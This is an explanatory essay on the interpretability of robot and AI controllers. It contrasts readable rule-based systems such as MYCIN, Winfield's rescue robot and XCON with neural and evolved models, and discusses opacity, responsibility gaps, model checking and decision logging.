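# Why a Machine's Reasoning Is Hard to Inspect: Logical Rules Compared with Evolved and Trained Models

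## What it means to inspect a machine's reasoning

A robot's controller turns its sensor readings into movements. Some controllers consist of rules that people wrote, while others come from an automatic search or a training process, so nobody wrote their contents. When a robot does something unexpected, someone has to inspect the controller to find the reason, and how much they can learn depends a good deal on the kind of controller.

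When a delivery robot stops halfway down a hospital corridor with nothing visible in its way, a technician may want to know three things: which steps inside the controller led to the stop, why the robot stopped instead of slowing down or steering around whatever it had detected, and whether it will stop again in another corridor. Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A technician with a full record of the steps may still not know what would have had to be different for the robot to keep going. Even a technician who knows that may be unable to predict whether the robot will stop in another corridor with a shinier floor.

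Suppose the controller is rule-based, meaning it consists of explicit statements of the form "if these conditions hold, do or conclude this". One rule might stop the motors whenever the forward distance reading falls below 40 centimetres. The trace, a record of the steps the controller took to produce this action, would contain the reading (say, 31 centimetres), the rule that matched it and the command to the motors. The technician reads the trace, checks the sensor and finds a smear on the glass.

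Now suppose the controller is a neural network, a model that computes by passing numbers through many weighted connections, with the weights set by training or evolution. Each unit in a simple network multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds up the products and puts the sum through a fixed function:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

With inputs of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 and weights of −1.3, 0.7 and 2.1, the weighted sum is −0.19. If f turns every negative sum into zero, the unit outputs zero. The technician can log this calculation and every other one in the network. A small network with 20 sensor inputs, 50 units in the middle and 2 motor outputs has 1,100 connections, so the complete trace of one decision contains 1,100 multiplications. All of them are correct, but none corresponds in any obvious way to a wall or a dirty lens.

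The weights may also come from an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidate solutions, scores them and keeps the better ones. It can produce networks or whole programs, and nobody has to understand the ones it keeps.

An engineer can log every step of any digital controller, including a neural network, but controllers differ in whether the logged steps mean anything to a person. People often call a neural network a black box, meaning a system whose inputs and outputs an observer can see but whose inner steps tell that observer nothing useful. The term wrongly suggests that the steps are hidden, when they can usually be read. Philosophers of science ran into the same difficulty with computer simulations. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, borrows the physicist Steven Weinberg's example of a computer that follows every molecule in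 a glass of water. It would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which its owner could not recognise turbulence or temperature, because the tape would describe only the movements of individual molecules.

European judges have taken a similar view of automated decisions about people. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) describes a case in which a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The customer was entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of all its steps would be a concise and intelligible enough explanation. In a credit case, it might be enough to tell the customer how far different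 personal data would have changed the result. The court preferred this kind of explanation to a complete trace, and it is close to an answer to the technician's question about why the robot stopped instead of doing something else.

### The argument for readable rules

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the contrast between readable and unreadable systems with a hypothetical case that people still repeat. A bank uses a machine learning algorithm to recommend mortgage applications for approval, and a rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the algorithm never receives the applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily, and when someone submits ten applications that human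 judges rate as equally good, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky think that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network or the product of directed evolution, it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, it judges applicants as it does. They expect it to be easier to inspect a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the applicant) or a Bayesian network (a diagram of how the probabilities of different facts depend on one another). An auditor might then discover that the algorithm uses address information and marks down people who were born in, or once lived in, very poor areas.

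The bank example is invented and cautiously worded, so it shows what could happen, not how often it does. Its decision tree is also a machine learner, and nobody at the bank wrote the branches. Bostrom and Yudkowsky are therefore comparing types of learned system, some of which a person can read, and their argument gives no reason to think that learning in itself makes a system unreadable. Even with a readable tree, an auditor must know the city to see that the addresses in it stand in for race.

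Around the same time, roboticists were having a related argument about machines that must act on moral rules. Jerry Kaplan, who taught artificial intelligence and ethics at Stanford University, objected to robots that extract their principles from example cases. Nobody writes those principles into the code, so he thought nobody could know why the program arrived at a particular one. Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology was designing software for military robots that checks each proposed action, such as firing a missile, against the laws of war and allows it only if they permit it. He did not want a robot to work out its ethical rules during a mission. Michael Fisher, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, was working with Alan Winfield, who had built a small rule-following rescue robot. Fisher expected people to fear robots whose behaviour they could not understand,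 and thought engineers could reduce that fear by analysing and proving the reasons for a robot's actions.

These claims support the same conclusion, but they are different. Kaplan's complaint is about where a rule came from. Arkin wants to know beforehand what the robot will do, which is the technician's question about the next corridor. Fisher makes a claim about software and a prediction about the public, and the prediction could be wrong even if the proofs were sound. Kaplan also admitted that people often do not know how to write explicit rules down, and that any list of them will be incomplete.

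### What the designer gives up

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias went through programming techniques one at a time and asked how much control a programmer keeps as artificial intelligence methods develop.

He starts with the procedural program, which a programmer writes statement by statement. In his account the programmer gives up nothing, because anyone with access can inspect the machine's memory, establish exactly what the program consists of and change a single line, and every error is the programmer's own. This is probably too optimistic. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that the people who built Deep Blue, the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its individual moves. They had good grounds to expect only that it would steer games towards a win. Being able to inspect a controller, or even having written every line of it, therefore does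 not guarantee being able to predict its behaviour.

In logic programs and expert systems, the programmer supplies facts and rules, and separate software searches them for conclusions in an order the programmer may not know. The programmer therefore loses control over the order of execution. Matthias does not think this is a serious loss, because the facts and rules remain in the machine as symbols that a person can check and correct.

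For Matthias, the break comes with neural networks, which replace the symbols with a matrix of weights that nobody can interpret directly. The designer still chooses the architecture and decides what the inputs and outputs stand for, but can find out what the network has learned only by presenting test patterns and watching the output. Matthias considers it even more important that nobody can look inside and see what information is missing. A technician could search a rule base for a rule about glass doors and find that there is none, but no comparable search exists for a table of weights. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, often while in use, makes inspection even harder. What the system has learned keeps changing, so test results go out of date, and the designer has to permit errors because the system learns from them.

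A genetic algorithm is an evolutionary algorithm that works on strings of symbols. In Matthias's example, it represents a route through a maze as a sequence of "left" and "right". The designer no longer composes the solution but still chooses the symbols and what each one means. In genetic programming, the evolutionary algorithm works on computer programs, and the result is a program that solves the problem. Matthias holds that the designer now loses even that minimal control, because machine-generated code stands between the designer and the product. He overstates the loss, because whoever sets up genetic programming normally still chooses the instructions from which the programs are assembled.

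The progression ranks techniques by how little of the result the designer decided, not by how hard the result is to read. For example, an evolved list of left and right turns comes later in the progression than a neural network but is much easier to follow.

### Who answers for the machine

Matthias used the progression to make an argument about blame. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they have enough control over, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose among alternatives. This works well enough for ordinary machines, because the operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do. The operator is responsible while the machine performs as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. Matthias then imagines a lift system that learns traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting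 for half an hour, so that she misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own parameters since delivery and that nobody could have predicted this failure, even if a mathematical proof shows that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap, and he thinks that giving up such machines is not a realistic way to close it.

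Philosophers have disputed this ever since. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard responds to Matthias by name and denies that technology creates any such gap. Kiener replies more constructively in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), arguing that accidents with AI leave too many responsible people, while others see none. Kiener begins with a lorry driver who runs over a child purely through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling for him to shrug and walk off. Kiener thinks that causing the harm and having a duty to guard against harm of that kind are enough to make the driver answerable, meaning that the family may demand an account from him and he owes them one.

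Kiener then applies this to a self-driving car. An engineer's software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car crashes, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. The engineer and the owner both contributed to the crash and had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. The testers and regulators may have to answer for it too.

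Kiener's reply is persuasive about who must answer for the harm, but it does little to settle who is to blame. Kiener accepts that a person who took due care can escape blame and still be answerable, so Matthias's worry that nobody may fairly be punished or made to pay could remain. The account that Kiener's driver owes also doesn't have to report what happened in detail. It can be something like "I did my best and it was beyond my control". The victim would know whom to ask, but whether anybody could explain why the car sped up depends on the controller.

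### Secrecy, lack of skill and the system itself

A person can fail to understand a controller for reasons that have little to do with how it computes. The usual classification comes from Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three sources of opacity in 2016. *Data over dialogue* (2025) sets them out in a discussion of medical AI. The first is intentional concealment, as when the maker of the corridor robot refuses to release its code. The second is technical illiteracy, as when the code is available but the technician cannot read it. The third is a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason and interpret meaning.

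A controller made only of simple rules can still be opaque because it is kept secret or because the reader lacks training, so only the mismatch matters when comparing rules with networks. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) observes that building explanation facilities into a system can help with the lack of training and with the mismatch, but that secrecy is hard to solve and in some cases nobody wants it solved.

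Humphreys defines opacity more exactly. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the steps that matter for justifying or explaining the result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. This definition makes opacity relative to a person and, taken strictly, also covers a rule base of 50,000 rules that no single engineer has read through.

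*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) applies Humphreys's definition to machine learning and argues that which elements count as relevant depends on who is asking. A bank teller who enters data into a loan-assessment system needs to know what the input fields mean, while the engineer who maintains it needs to know which inner variables to change. Zednik notes that developers can usually see every weight in their network, yet are often the first to ask for further explanation. Many networks form internal representations of abstract properties that do not correspond neatly to single weights, and an explanation may need to refer to those representations.

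This also explains why people can know exactly how a network was produced and still not understand it. As *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) explains, the training procedure is transparent, but the finished network is opaque. The procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error, and beginning students write their own versions of it. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses Humphreys's later idea of "representational opacity" and gives a reason why even a patient expert might fail to understand a network. The features that the network constructs may not correspond to anything with a clear meaning for scientists in the field.

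It is not settled whether better tools could overcome this last kind of opacity. Zednik takes "impossible" in Humphreys's definition to mean impossible given practical limits on time, money and computing power. On his reading, tools that use these resources more efficiently reduce what nobody can know, though some systems may stay opaque even to the best tools. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not arise from the investigator's limitations at all. If Zednik is right about the hospital robot, a better instrument or another month of work may show the technician why it stopped, but if the robot is one of Alvarado's cases, they may not, and the hospital would do better to ask whether it wants that kind of controller in its corridors.

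## Tracing a decision through a rule-based robot

The trace of a rule-based controller's decision lists the facts stored in the controller, such as "obstacle ahead", then the rules whose conditions those facts met, and finally the action. If more than one rule applied, the trace must also show how the controller chose between them, because a robot cannot turn left and drive straight on at the same time. A technician reads the trace backwards, from the action to the rule that produced it, then to the facts that met the rule's conditions, and then to the sensor that supplied each fact.

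### A corridor robot with four rules

A hypothetical corridor robot has three yes-or-no sensors, which detect an obstacle ahead, an obstacle on the left and a low battery. Several times a second, its controller checks four rules in order of priority and carries out the first one whose condition holds.

| Priority | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obstacle ahead and obstacle left | Turn right |
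| 2 | Obstacle ahead | Turn left |
| 3 | Battery low | Stop |
| 4 | None (always applies) | Go forward |

A nurse sees the robot turn left in the middle of a corridor and wants to know why. The technician finds this entry in the log:

```
Cycle 418
Facts:           obstacle ahead = yes
                 obstacle left  = no
                 battery low    = no
Conditions met:  rule 2 (turn left), rule 4 (go forward)
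Conflict:        rule 2 has priority over rule 4
Action:          turn left
```

The robot turned left because the front sensor reported an obstacle, and the rule for turning left has priority over the rule for going forward. It turned left rather than right because the left side was clear. The technician can check whether there was an obstacle in the corridor.

The nurse might also ask why the robot did not go forward. The log does not directly show this, because it records only what happened. The technician therefore copies the recorded facts, changes "obstacle ahead" to "no" and runs the rules again. This time only the go-forward rule applies, and the robot goes forward. If the technician changes only the battery fact, the robot still turns left, so the battery did not affect the decision. The European court suggested the same form of explanation for credit decisions.

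The method works here because the action depends only on the three facts and the rules. If the controller also used a timer, a random number or a memory of its previous turn, the technician would have to restore those as well before running it again.

Changing one fact is not always enough to make the robot go forward. If the battery had also been low in cycle 418, the robot would still have turned left, because the obstacle rule has priority. Removing only the obstacle would have made it stop, and charging only the battery would have left it turning left. It would have gone forward only if both facts had changed, so a technician who tried them one at a time might wrongly conclude that nothing could have made it go forward.

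Three yes/no sensors allow only eight combinations, so the technician can check all of them. The robot goes forward in the two cases where the way ahead is clear and the battery is not low. The technician then knows what the robot will do in any other corridor if they know what its sensor readings will be there.

### MYCIN's WHY and HOW

In the 1970s, programmers automated this kind of backward reading in MYCIN, a program that helped doctors identify the bacteria causing an infection and choose drugs to treat it. Medical experts supplied its rules. The program started from a goal, such as identifying an organism, and searched for rules that could reach it. The conditions of those rules became new goals, which the program tried to meet by applying more rules or asking the doctor.

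Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, describe how MYCIN stored a record of its reasoning in a "history tree". Each node held a goal and a record of how the program had tried to reach it, including whether each rule it tried had succeeded and, if not, why. During the consultation, the doctor could use the command WHY to move up the tree towards the program's larger goals, and HOW to move down towards the evidence.

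In one example, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. MYCIN displays its current goal, finding the category of the organism, and the rule it is using. It has already established that the organism is rod-shaped, has a negative Gram stain (a standard laboratory test) and can grow with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN moves up one level and shows that it needs the category to identify the organism, along with the rule that connects the two.

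The doctor then uses HOW to ask about the oxygen condition. MYCIN displays the rule that supplied it, with a weight of 0.8 for an organism that can live with or without oxygen and 0.2 for one that lives without it. When the doctor uses HOW on the Gram stain, MYCIN has no rule to display because the doctor supplied that result in answer to question 11, so the chain ends there, just as the corridor robot's chain ends at a sensor reading.

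The nurse's question about turning left is closer to HOW than to WHY, because she asks where a decision came from. MYCIN could also answer questions about conclusions it had not reached. It looked for rules that would have produced the missing conclusion and reported why it had not been able to use them. For example, one rule could identify the organism as *Neisseria* only if it was spherical, but the organism was a rod.

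Reporting a failed condition is quicker than changing a fact and running everything again, but the answer is weaker, because another rule might have changed the outcome even if that condition had held. In the corridor robot, the go-forward rule never has a failed condition to report. When it doesn't take effect, the reason is that rules with higher priority override it.

MYCIN could display its rules in English because programmers had built them from a library of 60 standard components, each with a template for translating it. They did not have to write a separate explanation for a new rule made from the same components. However, the explanation software relied on what programmers knew about the interpreter, the part of MYCIN that decided when to try each rule. They had written this knowledge into small routines, each of which answered one type of question, and the software did not read the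 interpreter's code itself. If somebody had changed the interpreter without updating these routines, MYCIN could have displayed a genuine rule and still given the wrong reason for using it.

The explanations also covered only the parts of the program written as rules. Programmers had at first written the part that selected drugs as ordinary code, so MYCIN could not justify its choice of drug the way it justified a diagnosis. Even for a diagnosis, the printed rule did not include the medical reasons for believing it, which matter when the rule itself is in doubt.

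### Robots that log their reasoning

A robot's decisions are harder to trace than a medical consultation because its surroundings keep changing while the program runs, and it may be doing several things at once. In some robots, a *belief-desire-intention agent* makes the high-level decisions. This type of program is organised around ideas from the philosophy of human action. Its "beliefs" are stored information, possibly wrong, about the robot's surroundings. Its "desires" are long-term goals, and its "intentions" are the goals it is currently pursuing, usually with the plans for reaching them. The program repeatedly updates its beliefs from the sensors, selects a plan or rule that fits them and carries out a step.

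Engineers often recommend rule-based agents because such agents can, in principle, explain their decisions. Koeman, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *The "why did you do that?" button* that researchers had done little to produce those explanations in practice. They built a prototype meant to answer questions from ordinary users as well as programmers.

Programmers usually look for faults by pausing a program and running it forwards from that point, but finding out why a robot did something requires working backwards. A complete log would make this possible, but it can slow the program down and give the reader too much detail. Koeman and colleagues adopted a method from earlier work on debugging, in which the software saves only the changes to the agent's state at each step and can reconstruct any earlier state from them. They also recorded events likely to be needed to answer a "why"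 question, including which plans were applicable, which one the agent selected and which intention it was working on.

The software can then build an explanation in stages. The robot performed an action because the conditions for that action held and the robot had already selected a plan that included it. The user can next ask why the robot selected that plan, which leads to an earlier event in the log.

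The search is harder when the robot does several things at once. Suppose a hospital robot's battery runs low while it is delivering linen, and its controller alternates between steps of the delivery and steps of a plan to recharge. Neighbouring log entries may then be unrelated. Koeman and colleagues gave each intention an identification number so that their software could follow one task through the log.

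The prototype leaves out some events and uses a dictionary to translate logical terms into everyday phrases. A reader who has never programmed a robot needs this help, but somebody has to write the dictionary and decide what to leave out, so an investigator would want the original log as well as the translation.

### The robot that kept changing direction

Alan Winfield's rescue robot shows why a technician may need to read more than one decision. *Towards an ethical robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an experiment with small wheeled robots in a 2.2 by 1.8 metre arena containing a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. One robot, standing in for a human, could not detect the hole and drove straight towards it. The rescue robot had its own destination, but it could move into the other robot's path and make it turn aside.

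Twice a second, software simulated about 30 possible moves by the rescue robot and predicted what would happen to both robots over the next ten seconds. The researchers illustrate this with only four moves and a danger score for each outcome: 0 for safe, 4 for a low-speed collision and 10 for falling into the hole.

| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
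| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects a move that is safe for the robot. Otherwise, it selects the move least dangerous for the human. Here the human's scores differ, so the robot moves ahead and to the right, risking a collision. Anybody with the table and the rule can check the decision in a few seconds. The physical robots used a somewhat less readable version that added a pull towards the destination to a stronger pull towards any robot in danger.

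The rescue robot succeeded in every run when it had one robot to protect. The researchers then sent two robots towards the hole at about the same time. Winfield's blog post, also called *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), reports the results of 33 runs. The rescue robot saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3, and neither in the other 14 (42%), even though it had enough time to save one.

The researchers found the reason by studying videos of the runs. The rescue robot would start towards one robot and almost immediately turn towards the other, losing so much time that it reached neither. Winfield called this dithering. The simulation started afresh every half second, and nothing in the rule favoured the robot the rescuer was already heading for, so a small change in position could reverse the choice.

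A log of the decisions would have led to the same explanation, but only if somebody read several entries in a row. One entry would show the robot heading for the robot on the left, and the next might show it heading for the one on the right. A technician who traced either decision alone would find nothing wrong, because the robot applied the same rule correctly both times.

The team had some reason to expect the failure. Winfield explains that they deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two endangered robots, partly because they thought ethicists should write it and partly because they wanted to test an evenly balanced dilemma. Winfield and colleagues call it surprising that the robot saved at least one of the others in about 58% of runs. They attribute these successes to small differences in starting times and positions, which meant that the software sometimes detected danger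 to one robot first. The team knew that their rule could not settle a tie, but Winfield's account suggests that they worked out exactly how the robot failed only after watching it.

A robot with rules as simple as this one's may still be unable to explain its decisions. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield wrote that the robot had to follow the rules in its code and could not justify its decisions afterwards. Its designers could, because they knew the rules and had recordings of the runs.

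### Checking every possible choice

A log covers only the runs that have taken place. In *model checking*, software examines every possible run of a program, or of a simplified model of it, to test whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the software produces an example of the failure. The technician did the same with the corridor robot's eight combinations, on a much smaller scale.

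Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, rebuilt the rescue experiment as a program they could check in this way. They replaced the arena with a five-by-five grid and put the hole in the centre. At each step, the robot could move to any square, and each of the two humans had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

The software proved that the robot always reached its destination. It could not prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because they sometimes did. Sometimes the hole lay between the robot and a human, and the robot could not go straight to the human without falling in itself. The researchers therefore checked a narrower property, that a human never fell in if the robot detected the danger and there was a safe path to that human. This was true for both humans.

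They also calculated that one human never fell into the hole, while the other fell in about 72% of the time. These figures are very different from the results of the physical experiment, which Dennis and colleagues attribute mainly to the crude grid. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, leaving the hole between it and the second human. The model was also poorly suited to studying dithering, because a robot that can cross the whole grid in one step cannot lose time by turning back halfway. The proof covered every possible run of the model, but the model left out this source of delay, which had caused the trouble in the physical robots.

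The researchers had more success when they removed the grid and checked only the part of the program that selects an action. They gave it four unnamed actions and let the checking software attach any combination of four bad outcomes to each: the human or the robot could fall into the hole, and either could be in a collision. That makes 65,536 combinations. In every case, the program selected an action that it predicted would send the human into the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action. The program therefore applied its priorities correctly whatever predictions it received, but this check did not test whether the predictions were correct.

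*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, by Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, describes a later redesign meant to make the robots' decision-making easier to read and check. The earlier robots combined several considerations into one score, so it was hard to see which one had determined the choice. The new program compares its options one consideration at a time, in a fixed order based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Danger to the human comes first, followed by any order the human has given and then danger to the robot. If two options are both safe enough for the human, the program treats them as equal on that point and moves on to the next consideration.

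When this program had two options to choose from, the model had 1,192 states, and the software verified each of three properties in less than a minute. With three options, the number of combinations grew so much that the researchers gave up after a week. They succeeded only after ruling out inconsistent comparisons, such as option A being safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A. Even then, the model had 1,708,076 states, and verifying each property took between 64 and 76 hours.

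The researchers had a good reason for that restriction. Without it, the software had found cases in which the options beat one another in a circle, so none was best and the program selected nothing. Bremner and colleagues argue that physical distances could not produce such a circle, and they suggest monitoring the working robot for violations of the assumption. They also consider three options enough for the proof, because the program adds three of its own when it predicts danger to the human. That argument is less convincing, since the robot in their rescue demonstration compared five.

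The software also checked a translation of the program into another programming language, and it took the predicted distances as given. The researchers say they cannot prove that a robot always does the right thing in an unpredictable world, but "we can show its actions are taken for the right reasons".

This kind of proof could help the hospital robot's technician by ruling out some explanations in advance. If engineers have proved that the program never prefers a more dangerous option when it has a safer one, and the robot still hits somebody, the technician can concentrate on the sensors, the predictions and the assumptions behind the proof. They will still need a record of the incident to find out which of these failed. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) argues that verifying a robot's behaviour does not by itself give the public good grounds to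 trust it, and that the robot must also be able to explain its decisions.

### What to record before an incident

Engineers have to decide in advance what a robot will record, because sensor readings that weren't stored can't be recovered after an accident. Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed fitting robots with an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store sensor data and information about the control processes that acted on them, and is meant to make the robot's decisions easier to inspect.

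Bremner and colleagues built a recorder of this kind into their robot. They argue that an investigator needs to be able to follow how the program got from the data to its conclusion, as well as see the sensor data and control processes. About once a second, the robot stores its beliefs, the rule it used and the comparisons that led to its choice. It also stores the positions of the robots and objects, the options it considered and the predicted results of each. Every item has a time stamp, so an investigator can match the items from the same moment.

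In one demonstration, a walking robot stood in for a human and headed towards a dangerous object. The rescue robot could go to the dangerous object, a safe object or one of three points where it might intercept the other robot. The log showed that going to either object or to the last interception point would have let the "human" get too close to danger. The two remaining points would both have put the rescue robot at risk, so it chose the one further from the dangerous object.

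The robot intercepted the other robot, but from the side rather than at the planned point, because the simulation had wrongly predicted how long the movements would take. An investigator could see where the two robots met from the sensor data alone, but would also need the predicted path to discover that the prediction was wrong.

The recorder must save the rules, including their order and numerical thresholds, as well as the data. An entry showing that rule 2 outranked rule 4 is of little use if the order has since changed and nobody kept the old version. In Bremner and colleagues' main experiments, the program treated any option that kept the "human" more than 1.5 metres from danger as safe enough. In a later demonstration they reduced this to 1 metre, and the robot intercepted the "human" much closer to the dangerous object. Without a record of the thresholds, an investigator could see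 the predicted distances in both logs but could not work out why they led to different choices.

Standards bodies and lawmakers have started to turn such advice into requirements. Bremner and colleagues referred to a draft standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which the IEEE, an international engineering association, has since published as IEEE 7001-2021. It sets out levels of transparency for different groups, including accident investigators, so a buyer can specify how much a robot must record and a tester can check whether it does. The standard is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it.

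From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) requires manufacturers to make it possible to keep a log of interventions in a machine and of the safety software versions uploaded after the machine goes on sale. The log must remain available for five years after each upload. It would help a technician establish which rules a robot was using on the day of an accident.

The regulation adds a requirement for machines that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour or logic evolves by itself. Their safety systems must be able to record data about safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A corridor robot with four fixed rules would probably be exempt, even though its decisions would be among the easiest to record in a useful form.

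Both duties exist so that a manufacturer can prove to a national authority that a machine complies with the regulation. They do not give the hospital's technician, or a patient the robot has knocked over, a right to read the log. Bremner and colleagues note that makers of partly autonomous vehicles already record data but have let only their own experts examine the data. They think outsiders should have access too, even if companies worry about being held liable for what the records reveal.

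## Where a logical trace stops explaining

A technician with a complete log and the right version of the rules may still be unable to explain what a robot did. Engineers encountered most of the reasons decades ago, in rule-based programs that advised doctors or worked out how to assemble computers.

### The reason for a rule is not in the rule

MYCIN, a medical program that could display the rules behind its conclusions, had a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 years old. If it rejected tetracycline for a six-year-old, the trace would contain the child's age and the rule. The trace would be correct, but a doctor would not learn from it how tetracycline affects children.

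William Clancey supplies the missing steps in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of his 1983 study of MYCIN. The drug builds up in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. Doctors consider this undesirable, so they avoid the drug. MYCIN stored none of these steps. Wallis and Shortliffe give a similar example, a rule that recommends two antibiotics together but doesn't record that they work better in combination against a serious *Pseudomonas* infection. They explain that MYCIN's rules often omit such mechanisms because the programmers designed them for efficiency.

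The missing reason matters most in unusual cases. If an infection might kill the child, a doctor who knows that the rule protects the teeth may break it. Someone who knows only the rule cannot tell whether breaking it would stain the child's teeth or endanger the child's life.

Clancey discovered how much was missing when he built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule about the causes of meningitis applied only if the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The programmers included the age condition because they assumed that children were not alcoholics. It had nothing to do with the disease, but it looked the same as the rule's medical criteria.

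A student could also easily mistake the order of MYCIN's questions for a medical strategy. The program tried the rules for each goal in the order people had entered them, so it might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because somebody had typed the alcoholism rule first.

To remedy this, Clancey wrote a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, the program explained that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat to reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defences. Clancey also helped rebuild MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which stored medical knowledge separately from the strategy for using it. The rebuilding took many hours of consultation with the original authors, because they had not recorded why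 each condition was in a rule.

William Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, pointed out in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981) that a program can translate its code into English but cannot justify it that way. Programmers need the justification only while they are writing the program, and they leave it out of the code. To keep those reasons, his XPLAIN system generated the program itself from medical facts and general principles of treatment, and recorded how it did so.

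Swartout applied this method to the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that adjusted doses of the heart drug digitalis. Low potassium and digitalis both make dangerous heart rhythms more likely, so the advisor reduces the dose when a patient's potassium is low. An ordinary trace would show only the potassium reading and the lower dose, but XPLAIN could also explain that the advisor lowered the dose because of this risk.

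Somebody still had to supply the facts and principles, and a reader could ask for the reasons behind those too. Clancey notes that a causal explanation can always go into more detail, and that the one for tetracycline soon leads to chemical bonding. A justification can also be wrong. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose", which helped them remember the connection even though biologists had discredited the explanation.

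Clancey had once regarded such justifications as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) describes them as design rationales written after the fact, which help people interpret and improve a rule but don't prove it right. XPLAIN's record could more justifiably be called a faithful explanation, meaning one that identifies what produced the behaviour, because the software had used the recorded facts and principles to write the code. The medical facts could still be wrong.

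### Rules that change one another's effects

Even when engineers know the reason for every rule, they may not know how the rules will interact. A well-known example is R1, later called XCON, a program that checked orders for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers could choose from hundreds of components, so most orders were unique. R1 added any missing parts and worked out how everything fitted together.

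John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University led the early work. His paper *The Formative Years* (1981) gives the rule counts for 1979 and 1980. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* gives a later figure from a 1983 talk, and *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) gives the last one.

| Date | Number of rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | About 250 | First demonstration |
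| September 1979 | About 750 | Ready for formal testing |
| June 1980 | About 500 | After a complete rewrite |
| December 1980 | About 850 | In use at Digital's US assembly plants |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Extended to all VAX-11 computers made in the US |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing every year |

The first 250 rules could handle simple orders. McDermott was surprised that R1 needed twice as many again for special situations.

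At each step, R1 compared all its rules with the current facts. If two rules applied and one used all the facts the other used plus others, it chose the more specific rule. This let programmers add an exception without editing the general rule, but a new rule could also change the effect of an old one.

Suppose the corridor robot worked this way and an engineer added the rule "if there is an obstacle ahead and the battery is low, stop". The robot would no longer turn left at an obstacle when its battery was low, even though the rule for turning left had not changed. The trace would show which rule took effect in a particular case, but a technician would need to know both rules to predict what the robot would do next.

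Digital tested R1 by having six experts examine its work on 50 orders. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and people at the company expected R1 to get at least 90% of orders right soon. Between May and December 1980, however, assembly plants filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. The reports fell fairly evenly into five categories, and only two concerned wrong or missing configuration rules. The others were errors in the component database, errors in the input and cases where R1 had done nothing wrong. McDermott concluded that R1 was still inexperienced after the test because it had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

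Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of possible situations, so *n* conditions give 2ⁿ combinations. The corridor robot's three sensors give eight combinations, 20 conditions give about a million, and 40 give about 1.1 trillion. Software that checked a million combinations a second would need about 13 days for 40 conditions and more than 36,000 years for 60. Many combinations cannot occur or make no difference, so a good checking program can skip them, but somebody first has to establish which ones are safe to skip.

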